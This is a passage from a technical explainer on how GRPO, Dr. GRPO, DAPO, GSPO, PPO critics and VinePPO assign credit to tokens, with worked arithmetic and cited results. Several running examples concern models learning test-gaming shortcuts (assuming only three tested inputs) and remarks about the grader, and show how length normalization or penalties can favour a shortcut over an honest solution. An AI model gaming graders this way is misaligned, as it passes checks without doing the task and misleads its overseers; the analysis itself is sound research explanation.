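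GRPO favours everything else in the passing response just as strongly. A neutral sentence with a probability of 0.2 has a 20% chance of being in the group's only passing response, and its net push is then about +2.1 on average. In the other 80% of cases its net push averages about −0.5, so the pushes cancel over many groups.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that for pass-or-fail scores the whole update for a group has a simple form. It is the standard deviation times the difference between the average gradient of the passing responses and that of the failing ones. For one sentence at a shared prefix, this becomes

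$$\text{net push} = G\,\sigma\,(f_{\text{pass}} - f_{\text{fail}})$$

where the two *f* are the shares of passing and failing responses that contain the sentence. With the sentence in three of four passes and one of four fails, that is 8 × 0.5 × (0.75 − 0.25), or +2 again. The standard deviation is largest when the group splits evenly, so although a lone pass has the largest advantage, an even split can push a sentence furthest.

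### Groups that teach nothing

If all the responses in a group pass, or all fail, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the question has no effect on the model in that step. On a question with pass rate *q*, this happens with probability *q*ᴳ + (1 − *q*)ᴳ. For groups of eight, that probability is below 1% at the running example's pass rate of 0.52, and about two thirds at a pass rate of 0.05.

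Bay and Yearick used the Big-Math dataset to estimate how common such groups are. It contains 215,608 mathematics problems and lists how often Llama-3.1-8B solved each one in 64 attempts. With groups of eight, 44% of the problems would yield no update, and with groups of 64, 17% still would. The model had solved 11% of the problems either always or never, and for those a larger group makes no difference. These figures are for one fixed model, and as training raises the pass rate on a question, more of its groups pass unanimously.

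### What dividing by the standard deviation changes

Dividing by σ changes how much each question counts, but not the direction of a sentence's average push at a single shared prefix. For a neutral sentence, the shares *f* are equal on average whatever the number of passes, so its average push is still zero. A sentence that raises the pass rate still gets a positive average push.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, criticized this as a "question-level difficulty bias". Questions that the model almost always or almost never solves have a small standard deviation, so dividing by it increases their weight. Liu and colleagues argue that an objective meant to raise the average score should not include this division, and their variant, Dr. GRPO, omits it.

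Bay and Yearick calculate that in very large groups, one extra percentage point of pass rate counts 2.3 times as much on a question solved 5% of the time as on one solved half the time. In effect, GRPO then maximizes the average of 2 arcsin √*q* over the questions instead of the average of *q*. In groups of eight, the point counts only about a third more on the 5% question, because two thirds of its groups contain no pass.

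Even so, the division can change whether training strengthens or weakens a sentence that helps on some questions and hurts on others. Suppose a sentence raises the pass rate by 5 points on questions the model solves 5% of the time, and lowers it by 6 points on questions it solves half the time. If both kinds of question are equally common and the model writes the sentence equally often on each, the sentence makes the model worse on average, and REINFORCE would weaken it. GRPO with groups of eight would strengthen it slightly, because it gives the harder questions 1.33 times as much weight, and 5 × 1.33 is more than 6.

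The extra weight also helps the model learn difficult questions. Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 questions with pass rates taken from Big-Math. After 150 steps, the average pass rate on the hardest quarter was 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. However, the simulation used a single parameter for each question instead of a language model, so the questions could not interfere with each other as they do in a real network.

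### Counting a response in its own average

Each response's score is part of the average that GRPO subtracts from it. A strict baseline must not depend on what the model sampled, and this one does, slightly. REINFORCE leave-one-out, or RLOO, avoids this by comparing each response with the average of the others, *b*. The relation between the two is

$$R_i - \mu = \frac{G-1}{G}\,(R_i - b_i)$$

When four of eight responses pass, the other seven scores for each passing response average 3/7, so its RLOO advantage is 1 − 3/7, or about 0.571. Seven eighths of that advantage is 0.5, which equals the response's score minus the average of all eight.

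So counting a response in its own baseline makes every push smaller by the same factor, 7/8 for a group of eight and 15/16 for a group of 16. This doesn't favour any token, and a slightly higher learning rate makes up for it. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) derives the same factor for tasks with several turns. The difference disappears once the trainer divides by the standard deviation, which shrinks by the same factor. *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) proves that standardized RLOO advantages are identical to GRPO's. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, compares GRPO's baseline to grading on a curve that includes the student's own score, and advises readers to expect only a modest difference from RLOO.

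Estimating the baseline from a few responses reduces accuracy somewhat. In the running example, the sentence appears in an average of 1.6 of eight responses, and the net push per group averages +0.24, with a standard deviation of 1.12. The signal is twice the noise after about 90 groups, or 700 responses, compared with 610 responses when using the exact baseline.

### Is this a credit assignment failure?

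Mishra and colleagues prove that GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, and conclude that it assigns credit between responses but not within them. If a response succeeds because of one correct step in the middle, they write, the update reinforces the irrelevant preamble and filler as much as that step.

This is correct for a single response, but GRPO might still distinguish the step from the filler over many responses because, as Mishra and colleagues note earlier in the same paper, the return minus the baseline equals, on average, the individual token's advantage. Their theorem gets one number per response because it uses the chance of success at the start of the response as the baseline for every token, instead of the chance at the token's own prefix.

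An example shows what this substitution costs. Suppose the model had a 30% chance of passing at the start, and good early work has raised it to 52% by the time it reaches the fork. Ignoring the division by σ, a pass now has an advantage of +0.70 and a fail −0.30. Responses with the sentence have an average advantage of 0.6 × 0.70 − 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.30, and responses without it have 0.5 × 0.70 − 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.20. The average push on the sentence is

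$$0.2 \times 0.8 \times 0.30 \;-\; 0.8 \times 0.2 \times 0.20 = 0.016$$

This is the same as with the correct baseline of 0.52. The early progress raises the advantage by 0.22 whether or not the model writes the sentence, so it cancels out. Only the noise increases, so the trainer needs about 800 responses instead of 610.

Mishra and colleagues say that GRPO's baseline introduces a bias that grows with each turn of a multi-turn task. The bias they calculate consists of the rewards from earlier turns and the change in the chance of success since the start. Neither part depends on which action the model chooses next, so neither changes the average update. Shen and colleagues prove this for the earlier rewards. Both parts do add noise, which can be substantial in a long task.

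"Failure" is a fair description in the sense that one response gives little information about which steps mattered. The word is too strong if it means that GRPO reinforces filler as much as the steps that matter. Zhang calls giving every token the same advantage a crude approximation that still works for shorter responses. He considers it increasingly uninformative for agents, which in one software-engineering setup averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. In a failed task of that length, a wrong tool call in the third turn gets the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it.

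### Credit from other tokens as noise

Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, describe the same problem as one of noise. They write a response's advantage as the sum of a contribution *a* from each token, so that the update on token *t* has two parts:

$$A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t) = a_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t) \;+\; \Big(\sum_{s \neq t} a_s\Big)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t)$$

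The first part is the token's own signal. Li and colleagues call the second part aliased credit, meaning credit for the effects of other tokens. In a long response, aliased credit varies much more than the signal, so a token with little influence on the answer gets an update that mostly reflects other tokens.

Whether the second part is only noise depends on how one defines the contributions, which Li and colleagues leave as unobserved quantities. The credit increments of Zhao and colleagues are a suitable definition. Under this definition, the aliased credit of the sentence about empty input is everything except the sentence's own +0.08. This aliased credit accounts for over 99% of the variance of the reward at this fork but has no effect on the average push.

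An experiment by Li and colleagues is consistent with this. As a control for their method, they multiplied each token's advantage by a random number between 0 and 1. This should have lowered scores if each token's exact multiplier mattered, but they barely changed. Random numbers unrelated to the token or the result add some noise but leave the direction of the average update unchanged. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 51.3 on a set of mathematics benchmarks after ordinary GRPO and 51.1 with random weights. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 57.3 and 56.8, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 47.8 both times. Li and colleagues' method, which gives more weight to tokens with more influence on the model's answer, reached 53.7, 59.5 and 49.7. Reducing the noise therefore seems to help, but the gains are modest next to those from plain GRPO, which, for example, raised the smallest model from 21.1 to 47.8. The responses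 were short, at most 1,024 tokens, and the method might make more difference in longer ones.

### Two directions per group

Mishra and colleagues also claim that GRPO's gradients collapse into about two directions. They trained Nemotron-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, with groups of two, four and eight responses. Every 50 steps, they took the gradient that each response contributed to a layer, stacked these as the rows of a matrix and computed its effective rank:

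$$r_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j s_j\right)^2}{\sum_j s_j^2}$$

The *s* are the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the rows extend in each independent direction. The effective rank would be 1 if all eight responses pushed the weights in the same direction, and 8 if they pushed equally hard in eight unrelated directions. The measured effective rank was about 2 for all three group sizes.

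In the abstract, Mishra and colleagues attribute this to the rule that the advantages in a group add up to zero. But their table lists a maximum possible rank of 3 for groups of four and 7 for groups of eight, so the rule alone can't reduce the rank to 2. Later, they offer only a hypothesis, that responses to the same question have similar wording and therefore similar gradients.

Unequal advantages probably explain part of the result. If seven of eight responses pass, the failing one gets seven times the weight of each passing one. Even if all eight gradients were equally large and unrelated, the effective rank would be only 3.5. A similar effect occurs if some responses have much larger gradients than others. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, and it has no comparison run in which each token had its own advantage, so it can't show that uniform credit causes the low rank.

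We can also conclude little from this result about a whole training step, which usually combines groups from many questions (32 for R1-Zero). The result doesn't limit credit to two sentences per group either, because moving the weights in one direction raises the probabilities of many tokens and lowers those of others. In the experiment, the model still learned faster with larger groups, which Mishra and colleagues attribute to a better estimate of the direction that separates passing responses from failing ones.

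## Dividing by length: GRPO, Dr. GRPO and DAPO

GRPO has one more step, which the formulas so far have left out. It divides each response's update by the number of tokens in that response. If response *i* has *T*ᵢ tokens and advantage *A*ᵢ, the update for a group of *G* responses is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid \text{prefix}_{i,t})$$

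Trainers call this length normalization. It gives a long response the same total weight as a short one, so each token's multiplier is the advantage divided by the response length. With an advantage of +1, the multiplier is 0.002 in a 500-token response and 0.0002 in a 5,000-token response, so each token in a sentence about the tests gets ten times the multiplier in the shorter response. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a toy example in which the gradient per token is 0.25 in a four-token response and 0.14 in a seven-token response.

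The PPO formula doesn't divide the loss by response length, but the code often does. All five open-source PPO implementations that Liu and colleagues checked (trl, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero) did so. This mismatch predates GRPO, and Liu and colleagues suspect that it comes from pre-training. Every training sequence there has the same length, so dividing by length means dividing by a constant, whereas response lengths vary in reinforcement learning.

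### When the division is a bias

If all responses had the same length, the division would only lower the learning rate. If one question has long responses and another short ones, the division changes how much each question counts, as dividing by the standard deviation does. The direction of a sentence's push can change only when the length depends on what the model does at the fork. The sentence's average push is then

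$$p\,(1-p)\left(\mathbb{E}\!\left[\tfrac{A}{T}\,\middle|\,\text{with}\right]-\mathbb{E}\!\left[\tfrac{A}{T}\,\middle|\,\text{without}\right]\right)$$

Subtracting a baseline did not bias the gradient in REINFORCE because the baseline did not depend on the next token. Here the trainer in effect subtracts *b*/*T*, which can bias the gradient because the response length *T* depends on that token.

Suppose the model writes "Let me think about how they will score this" and then deliberates for 500 tokens without changing its solution. The response grows from 500 to 1,000 tokens, and the pass rate stays the same. REINFORCE would treat the sentence as neutral, but GRPO does not in a group with an average score of 0.5. The table leaves out the division by the standard deviation, which would double all the numbers.

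| Chance of success at the prefix | Average multiplier without the sentence | Average multiplier with the sentence | Push on the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.0008 | +0.0004 | Down |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | None |
| 0.1 | −0.0008 | −0.0004 | Up |

The deliberation spreads the likely outcome over more tokens, so each token gains less on a promising path and loses less on a failing one. The difference of 0.0004 is twice the per-token reward increase from a sentence that raises the pass rate by 10 points without lengthening a 500-token response, which is 0.0002.

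The effect can even outweigh the sentence's influence on the result. If the deliberation raised the chance of success from 0.9 to 1, its multiplier would be 0.5/1,000 = 0.0005. That is still below 0.0008, so GRPO would make the deliberation rarer. If it lowered the chance from 0.1 to 0, its multiplier would be −0.0005. That is above −0.0008, so GRPO would make the deliberation more common.

Dividing by length can also favour shortcuts. Suppose that at some prefix an honest solution takes 5,000 tokens and always passes, while the thought "they can only be testing the three inputs in the description" leads to a 500-token response that passes 60% of the time. If the group's average reward is 0.5, the average multiplier on each token is (1 − 0.5)/5,000 = 0.0001 for the honest solution and (0.6 − 0.5)/500 = 0.0002 for the shortcut. The update therefore favours the shortcut, whereas REINFORCE would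 favour the honest solution.

A short remark about the grader hardly changes the length of a response. Adding 20 tokens to a 5,000-token response with a 0.1 chance of success is worth as much as raising the pass rate by 0.16 percentage points. Dividing by length therefore matters mainly for remarks that start a long deliberation.

The effect partly cancels across a group's paths. The chances of success at different prefixes average to the group's pass rate, so a habit that appears equally often on good and bad paths gets no net push from the division. But a model probably deliberates more when it is stuck. If it writes the sentence 30% of the time on the failing path and 10% on the promising one, the upward push is more than twice the downward push. The model can also learn to deliberate about the grader mainly when an attempt is going badly.

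### Dr. GRPO

Liu and colleagues named this effect "response-level length bias" in March 2025. DeepSeek-AI had reported that R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer during training, and many researchers took this as a sign of developing reasoning ability. Liu and colleagues argued that dividing by length could be part of the reason for the growth. Dr. GRPO therefore removes both this division and the division by the standard deviation. In code, the trainer divides by a constant instead of the response length, such as the maximum number of tokens the model may write. The deliberation in the table is then neither encouraged nor discouraged on any path.

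They compared GRPO and Dr. GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using questions from the MATH training set and a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Responses grew longer as the reward rose with both algorithms, but only GRPO's kept growing after the reward levelled off. On test questions, accuracy was similar, but Dr. GRPO's incorrect responses were much shorter. The difference in length fits the arithmetic for failing paths, but Dr. GRPO removes both divisions at once, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

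After 27 hours of Dr. GRPO training on eight A100 graphics processors, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 51.4% on five mathematics benchmarks. Before training, it averaged 38.2% with its best prompt format. Other groups had trained two comparable models using PPO code that divides by length, and these scored 46.6% and 43.0% under the same limit on response length. Those projects also used different questions and prompts, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of dividing by length.

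Liu and colleagues' measurements of R1-Zero suggest that dividing by length was not the main cause of its long responses. On 500 MATH questions, the average correct response grew from 621 characters in the base model to 4,965 in R1-Zero, and the average incorrect response from 1,039 to 8,206. Both grew about eightfold. A strong length bias should have lengthened the incorrect responses much more than the correct ones. The comparison is rough because R1-Zero solves many questions that the base model failed.

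Other developers have since adopted the constant divisor. The trl library now offers it as an option, which *ENIGMA* (2025) used. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) describes a model that lists the objects in crowded images, where a longer response contains more objects. Early in training, short lists were more likely to have a positive advantage. Dividing by length magnified this and pushed the model towards listing fewer objects, so the developers switched to the constant.

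### DAPO divides by the total

*DAPO* (2025) describes a different fix. It divides by the total number of tokens in all the responses, so that every token has the same weight. *HISPO* (2026) writes out the resulting gradient, which apart from the clipping is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{\sum_j T_j}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid \text{prefix}_{i,t})$$

In a group of one 500-token and one 5,000-token response, DAPO divides every token's advantage by 5,500. *DAPO* argues that under GRPO's average, the model learns too little from good long responses. It also gets too weak a penalty for very long bad ones, which often contain gibberish and repetition, so responses grow longer.

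A small bias remains because a response's own tokens count toward the total. In a group of eight 500-token responses, doubling the length of one raises the total from 4,000 to 4,500. That lowers the multiplier by 11%, compared with 50% under GRPO. If the total covers a batch of 512 such responses, the drop is 0.2%.

Some researchers object that long responses now have too much influence. *DCPO* (2025) gives the example of a 500-token response with an advantage of 1 and a 1,500-token response with an advantage of 0.5. The longer response contributes 0.375 to the loss and the shorter one 0.25, even though the shorter one's advantage is twice as large. *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) points out that failing responses dominate the update if they are longer than passing ones. With four passes of 500 tokens and four fails of 1,000, the fails get two thirds of the token weight. The paper also criticizes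 GRPO's average for giving every response equal weight regardless of length.

Both objections assume that each response should carry a fixed weight. A longer response contributes more terms to the policy gradient, which does not distort the average update at any single fork. The extra terms add noise, as He and colleagues measured, and dividing by length reduces that noise but introduces the bias. The alternative in *DCPO* averages over the tokens within each response, as GRPO does, so it keeps the bias.

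*Learning When to Think* (2026) trains a model to choose between brief and long modes of reasoning. It sums the loss over each response's tokens, because GRPO's average would give weaker updates to tokens in the long mode, which handles the hardest problems.

### One ratio for the whole response

The division can also enter less visibly. Trainers that reuse a batch compare each token's current probability with its probability when the model wrote it. A variant of GRPO called GSPO combines these token ratios into a single ratio for the response, their geometric mean:

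$$s_i = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T_i}\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t})}\right)^{1/T_i}, \qquad \nabla_\theta s_i = s_i\,\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t})$$

The exponent 1/*T* becomes a factor of 1/*T* in the gradient, so GSPO has the same length bias. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) cancels this factor by multiplying each response's loss by its length.

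They argue that the bias shortens responses when accuracy is high and lengthens them when it is low, but that in plain GRPO its impact is "not very significant" because passing and failing responses roughly balance. The arithmetic supports the second point, since the advantages in a group add up to zero at any accuracy. A choice at the very start that changes the length but not the pass rate is therefore neither encouraged nor discouraged on average. GSPO upsets this balance because it drops whole responses whose ratio has moved too far, and the usual limits are tighter for failing responses than for passing ones. It therefore drops more failing responses, and the passing ones that remain push the model toward shorter responses.

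In their experiments, the responses of a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, became much shorter under GSPO but not under GRPO. When they added harder mathematics questions to the training data, responses lengthened under GSPO too, so the training tasks also affected length. Removing the bias raised the average response length of two text models from 2,611 to 3,940 tokens and from 6,757 to 11,014. The two models' scores on AIME 2024 rose from 11.8% to 14.7% and from 76.7% to 83.6%.

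So removing the division lengthened responses here and shortened them in the Dr. GRPO experiment. Both results are possible because the division has opposite effects on length for promising and failing paths, and clipping can change which effect is larger.

### Other causes of longer responses

In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model only on its failing responses and another only on its passing ones. The length bias should be easy to detect in the first copy, because it had no passing responses to offset the push from failing ones towards long outputs. To check whether the bias explained their results, they repeated the training without it, and the pattern stayed the same. The model trained on failures scored 35.0% on AIME 2024 with the bias and 33.2% without it. Limiting responses to 8,192 tokens, which hurts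 models that write at length, lowered its score by 5.3 points with the bias and 4.9 without.

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, give more weight to the algorithm. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown, a number puzzle. With GRPO, the average length of incorrect responses first fell and then rose substantially, while correct responses lengthened only slightly. This is probably not only because the remaining failures came from harder puzzles, since a run trained only on correct responses also had fewer and fewer failures, but its incorrect responses did not lengthen in this way. Samineni and colleagues attribute the lengthening to uniform credit combined with length scaling. The scaling is the more likely cause, since uniform credit alone does not, on average, make a useless sentence more or less probable.

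In the largest of these runs, *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a trillion parameters. In the first stage, they summed over all tokens without dividing by length, because they wanted to encourage longer reasoning. They also raised the limit on response length in steps from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens, and responses grew longer throughout. They then fine-tuned the base model on shortened versions of the correct responses. In the second stage of reinforcement learning, they divided by length because they expected responses to grow without bound otherwise. Accuracy on AIME 2026 was 84.2% after the first stage and 92.5% after the second.

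Summing over tokens does not reward length in itself, so responses must have grown longer in the first stage for other reasons. Longer reasoning probably raised the pass rate on hard problems, and the rising token limit left room for it. But not all the extra length was useful. In a test on a smaller model, a limit of 32,000 tokens produced much longer responses than a limit of 16,000 but barely improved the reward.

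*Anti-Length Shift* (2026) offers an explanation of why responses to easy questions grow needlessly long. During training, responses lengthened even on questions that the model always solved, where every GRPO advantage is zero. Words that signal further reasoning also became more common on easy and hard questions alike. Because the model uses the same weights for all questions, reinforcing these words on hard questions probably leads it to use them everywhere, and each one tends to start another stretch of reasoning. A habit of deliberating about the grader could spread in the same way.

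Longer responses can have causes other than unbiased or token-level training, and they are not always better. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that DAPO's loss consistently produced longer responses than GRPO's, but not necessarily more accurate ones. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), plain GRPO shrank responses to almost nothing, while a richer reward made them grow without limit until the developers added a length penalty.

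### What a length penalty does to useless sentences

A length penalty subtracts something from the reward for each token. With a penalty of *λ* per token and a sentence that adds Δ*T* tokens, the average push under REINFORCE is

$$p\,(1-p)\,\big(q_1 - q_0 - \lambda\,\Delta T\big)$$

Unlike division by length, the penalty pushes in the same direction on every path. With a penalty of 0.1 per 1,000 tokens, the useless 500-token deliberation gets an average push of 0.16 × −0.05, or −0.008, whether the attempt is going well or badly. The sentence about empty input raises the pass rate by 10 points, so its average push stays positive as long as it adds fewer than 1,000 tokens.

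A short useless remark is much harder to remove. The penalty for twenty extra tokens is 0.002, which gives an average push of −0.00032. At the noise level of the earlier example, a trainer would need about 1.5 million rollouts to detect this push, compared with 610 for the useful sentence. The push could become noticeable only if the effects of many such remarks added up in the shared weights.

On easy questions, where all the responses in a group may pass, their scores then differ only through the penalty. GRPO's division by the standard deviation magnifies those differences, however small the penalty is. If the lengths in the group have a standard deviation of 1,000 tokens, a 20-token remark lowers its response's advantage by 0.02, a tenth of the 0.2 that the useful sentence adds in an evenly split group. Without the penalty, all the responses would have the same score and GRPO would give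 each an advantage of zero, so the remark would have no effect.

Mu and colleagues used a penalty of this kind. On questions the model solved at least 75% of the time, they scored each correct response higher if it was shorter than the average correct response and lower if it was longer. This cut the average response length on four mathematics benchmarks by 25.8%, from 6,057 to 4,492 tokens. They chose a version of the model whose accuracy on a validation set had fallen by no more than one point. Simply limiting responses to 8,192 tokens during training cut the length by only 5.6%.

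Many length penalties do not discourage ordinary useless sentences. The one that Liu, Yin and colleagues used for their text models starts only at about 28,700 tokens, near the limit of 32,768, and subtracts at most 0.3 from the reward. It discourages runaway responses but does not penalize a useless paragraph in a 5,000-token response.

*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) lets the sign of the length term vary by question. The trainer compares the longer responses in each group with the shorter ones and rewards length if the longer ones were more accurate. On those questions, the length term rewards even a useless sentence because it makes the response longer. The comparison also can't establish that length affects accuracy, since a response may be long because the model got lost, and then its length didn't cause the failure.

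Penalties can remove useful reasoning too. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compared several methods of length control on three models and found that accuracy in mathematics and programming peaked at an intermediate length. A penalty also increases the incentive to take shortcuts. The response that returns only the three expected results is 4,500 tokens shorter than the honest solution, so a penalty of 0.1 per 1,000 tokens favors it in the update by as much as a pass rate 45 percentage points higher would.

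## PPO's value network and methods that score single steps

Unlike REINFORCE and GRPO, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) gives each token its own advantage. It computes these advantages with a value network, or critic, which predicts the final score from a partial response. An accurate critic predicts the model's chance of success from that point. In the running example, the prediction is 0.52 before the choice, 0.60 after the sentence about empty input and 0.50 after any other continuation.

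*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual setup, in which the critic often starts as a copy of the language model with the last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the critic to reduce the squared difference between its prediction at each prefix and the response's final score. That score is only 0 or 1, so the critic has to learn averages over many similar prefixes. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the critic and its optimizer take up 112 GB of GPU memory.

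### From predictions to advantages

The one-step error of a token is the change in the critic's prediction when the model writes that token. Write *V*ₜ for the prediction just before token *t*. Then

$$\delta_t = V_{t+1} - V_t, \qquad \delta_T = R - V_T$$

where the second formula is for the last token, after which the actual score *R* replaces the prediction. With an accurate critic, this is the credit increment of Zhao and colleagues. PPO combines the one-step errors of a token and everything after it into generalized advantage estimation:

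$$A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The parameter *λ* lies between 0 and 1 and determines how much the later errors count. With *λ* = 0, only the token's own one-step error remains. With *λ* = 1, all the predictions except the first cancel, because each appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and the advantage is *R* − *V*ₜ. In the running example, this gives:

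| Sentence written? | Result | Advantage with λ = 0 | Advantage with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Pass | +0.08 | +0.48 |
| Yes | Fail | +0.08 | −0.52 |
| No | Pass | −0.02 | +0.48 |
| No | Fail | −0.02 | −0.52 |

With *λ* = 1, the average advantage of the sentence is 0.6 × 0.48 − 0.4 × 0.52, which is again +0.08. The average push on its logit is 0.016 with either setting, but *λ* = 0 is much less noisy. With *λ* = 0, the push is +0.064 in every rollout that contains the sentence and +0.004 in every rollout that doesn't, so it never has the wrong sign. Its standard deviation is 0.024, compared with 0.20 for *λ* = 1, and a trainer needs about nine rollouts instead of 610 before the signal is twice the noise.

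An accurate critic therefore removes noise without changing what training rewards, including shortcuts. If the thought "they can only be testing the three inputs in the description" raises the chance of passing from 0.1 to 0.6, it gets +0.5 credit every time, and the model learns the shortcut faster than it would with broadcast credit.

Trainers usually choose a value of *λ* between the two extremes, and in long responses the exact value matters a lot. Suppose the critic's prediction stays the same after the sentence and rises only 300 tokens later, when the model writes the code that handles empty input. With *λ* = 0.99, the sentence gets about 5% of that rise, and with *λ* = 0.95 it gets practically nothing. The credit goes to the code instead. If the model was almost certain to write that code after the sentence, this credit has little effect, because training barely changes the probability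 of a token that is already near certain.

### When the critic is wrong

With *λ* = 1, the formula uses only the critic's prediction from before the token, which acts as a baseline, so the critic's errors add noise but no bias. With a lower *λ*, the formula also uses the prediction after the token, so if the critic overrates a sentence, training reinforces it.

A critic could overrate a neutral sentence that is only correlated with success. In the earlier example with an easy and a hard problem, a critic that could not distinguish the two would predict 0.50 before the choice and 0.74 after the neutral sentence, because the model writes that sentence more often on the easy problem. With *λ* = 0, the sentence would get +0.24 every time on both problems, although it helps on neither. A real critic receives the question as input, so its error would be smaller, but it could still overrate the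 sentence when its estimate of the question's difficulty is wrong. REINFORCE and GRPO avoid this because they use the scores themselves instead of a critic's predictions.

Kazemnejad and colleagues tested how accurate the critic was when they trained DeepSeekMath 7B with PPO on MATH, a set of competition problems. They estimated the true chance of success at a step by having the model continue from that point 256 times. The critic's predictions were off by 0.11 on average, more than the 0.08 that the sentence in the running example is worth. It gave high predictions to some prefixes with almost no chance of success and low predictions to some good ones.

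In another test, they sampled five possible next steps from the same prefix and checked whether the critic gave the best one the highest prediction. For most of the training run, it did little better than chance, even though its explained variance, a standard measure of fit, was 0.7 to 0.9. A critic can fit the scores well by telling easy questions from hard ones and promising attempts from hopeless ones, even if it can't rank similar next steps. This suggests that PPO's one-step errors are weak evidence of whether a particular sentence about the tests was useful.

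The critic's predictions also got worse towards the end of a response. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that the beginnings of responses resemble the training data, so the critic can rely on memorization there, while later steps are more varied.

They also found that most steps have almost no advantage. In one of their examples, the model has a 40% chance of solving an algebra problem. Its second step, which multiplies out a product of complex numbers, raises the chance to 100%, and the other four steps leave it unchanged.

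Even so, PPO outperformed GRPO in their experiments. DeepSeekMath 7B scored 42.8% on MATH after PPO and 36.4% after GRPO, up from 32.8% before either. With RhoMath, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, the difference on MATH was only 0.3 points. The critic probably still helps as a baseline, because it can estimate how well a response is going overall.

### Eligibility traces without a critic

In *GRPO-λ*, Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues (2025) try to keep the benefit of *λ* without training a critic. They rewrite generalized advantage estimation so that each one-step error updates the current token and, with decreasing weight, the tokens before it. This decaying record of earlier actions is known as an eligibility trace. Without a critic to compute the one-step errors, they replace each one with the response's GRPO advantage.

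This substitution has a consequence that follows from the formula. Before clipping, a token with *d* tokens after it gets the multiplier

$$A\,(1+\lambda+\lambda^2+\dots+\lambda^d) = A\,\frac{1-\lambda^{d+1}}{1-\lambda}$$

With *λ* = 0.99, the weight on *A* is 1 for the last token, about 64 for a token 100 places earlier, and almost 100 for anything much earlier still. The weight depends only on the token's position, so a sentence about the tests would get the same weight as an irrelevant remark in the same place. The average push on the sentence about the tests would keep its sign, and a neutral sentence far from the end would stay almost exactly neutral.

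The method still improved results when Parthasarathi and colleagues trained models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics. On five benchmarks, the models scored about 3 points higher on average than with GRPO, and the 7B model gained 4.5 points. They also report gains from a variant that multiplies each token's update by a weight that starts at 1 and grows along the response, so that early tokens count least. If opposite weightings both help, the gains probably don't come from finding the tokens that matter.

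Part of their motivation is that GRPO's group average is a poor estimate of the chance of success later in the response, but this error only adds noise, as shown earlier.

### Resampling from the middle of a response

A trainer can also estimate the value of a prefix directly, by having the model continue from it several times. VinePPO, a method from Kazemnejad and colleagues, splits each response into steps, samples nine extra continuations from the start of each step, and uses the share that pass as the value at that point. Every token in a step gets the same advantage, which is the change in value from the step's start to its end. The extra continuations are used only to estimate value, not for training. The estimate is unbiased for any number of continuations, and sampling more reduces the noise.

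Since VinePPO differed from their PPO runs only in how it estimated values, the comparison isolates the effect of better credit:

| Model and benchmark | GRPO | PPO | VinePPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath 7B, MATH | 36.4 | 42.8 | 46.0 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, GSM8K | 74.8 | 78.9 | 80.1 |
| RhoMath 1.1B, MATH | 17.8 | 18.1 | 23.0 |
| RhoMath 1.1B, GSM8K | 44.6 | 50.1 | 53.4 |

RhoMath scored 19.9 on MATH with one continuation per step instead of nine, and 21.2 with three. Each VinePPO training iteration took up to twice as long as PPO's for the larger model and up to five times as long for the smaller one. But VinePPO needed fewer iterations, and reached PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of the time for the larger model and one third for the smaller one.

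None of the studies in this section tracked sentences about graders, so the effects on such sentences described here are inferred from how the methods work. For the sentence about empty input, VinePPO would estimate the +0.08 with a standard deviation of about 0.23, which is less noise than a single pass or fail gives. The signal would be twice the noise after about 145 rollouts instead of 610, but each rollout would need many extra continuations.

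The difference is larger for a remark such as "That should satisfy the checker", written after the model has found a correct solution. If the model always passes from that point, resampling gives the remark exactly zero credit in every rollout, whereas GRPO gives it zero credit only on average. Resampling still reinforces a successful shortcut, because the same grader scores the continuations.

The compute required grows quickly with response length. In *RREDCoT*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) spent 100 GPU-hours estimating values this way for only 30 competition questions, with at most 40 segments per response. Cutting the continuations short to save time left many unfinished, including some that would have reached the right answer.

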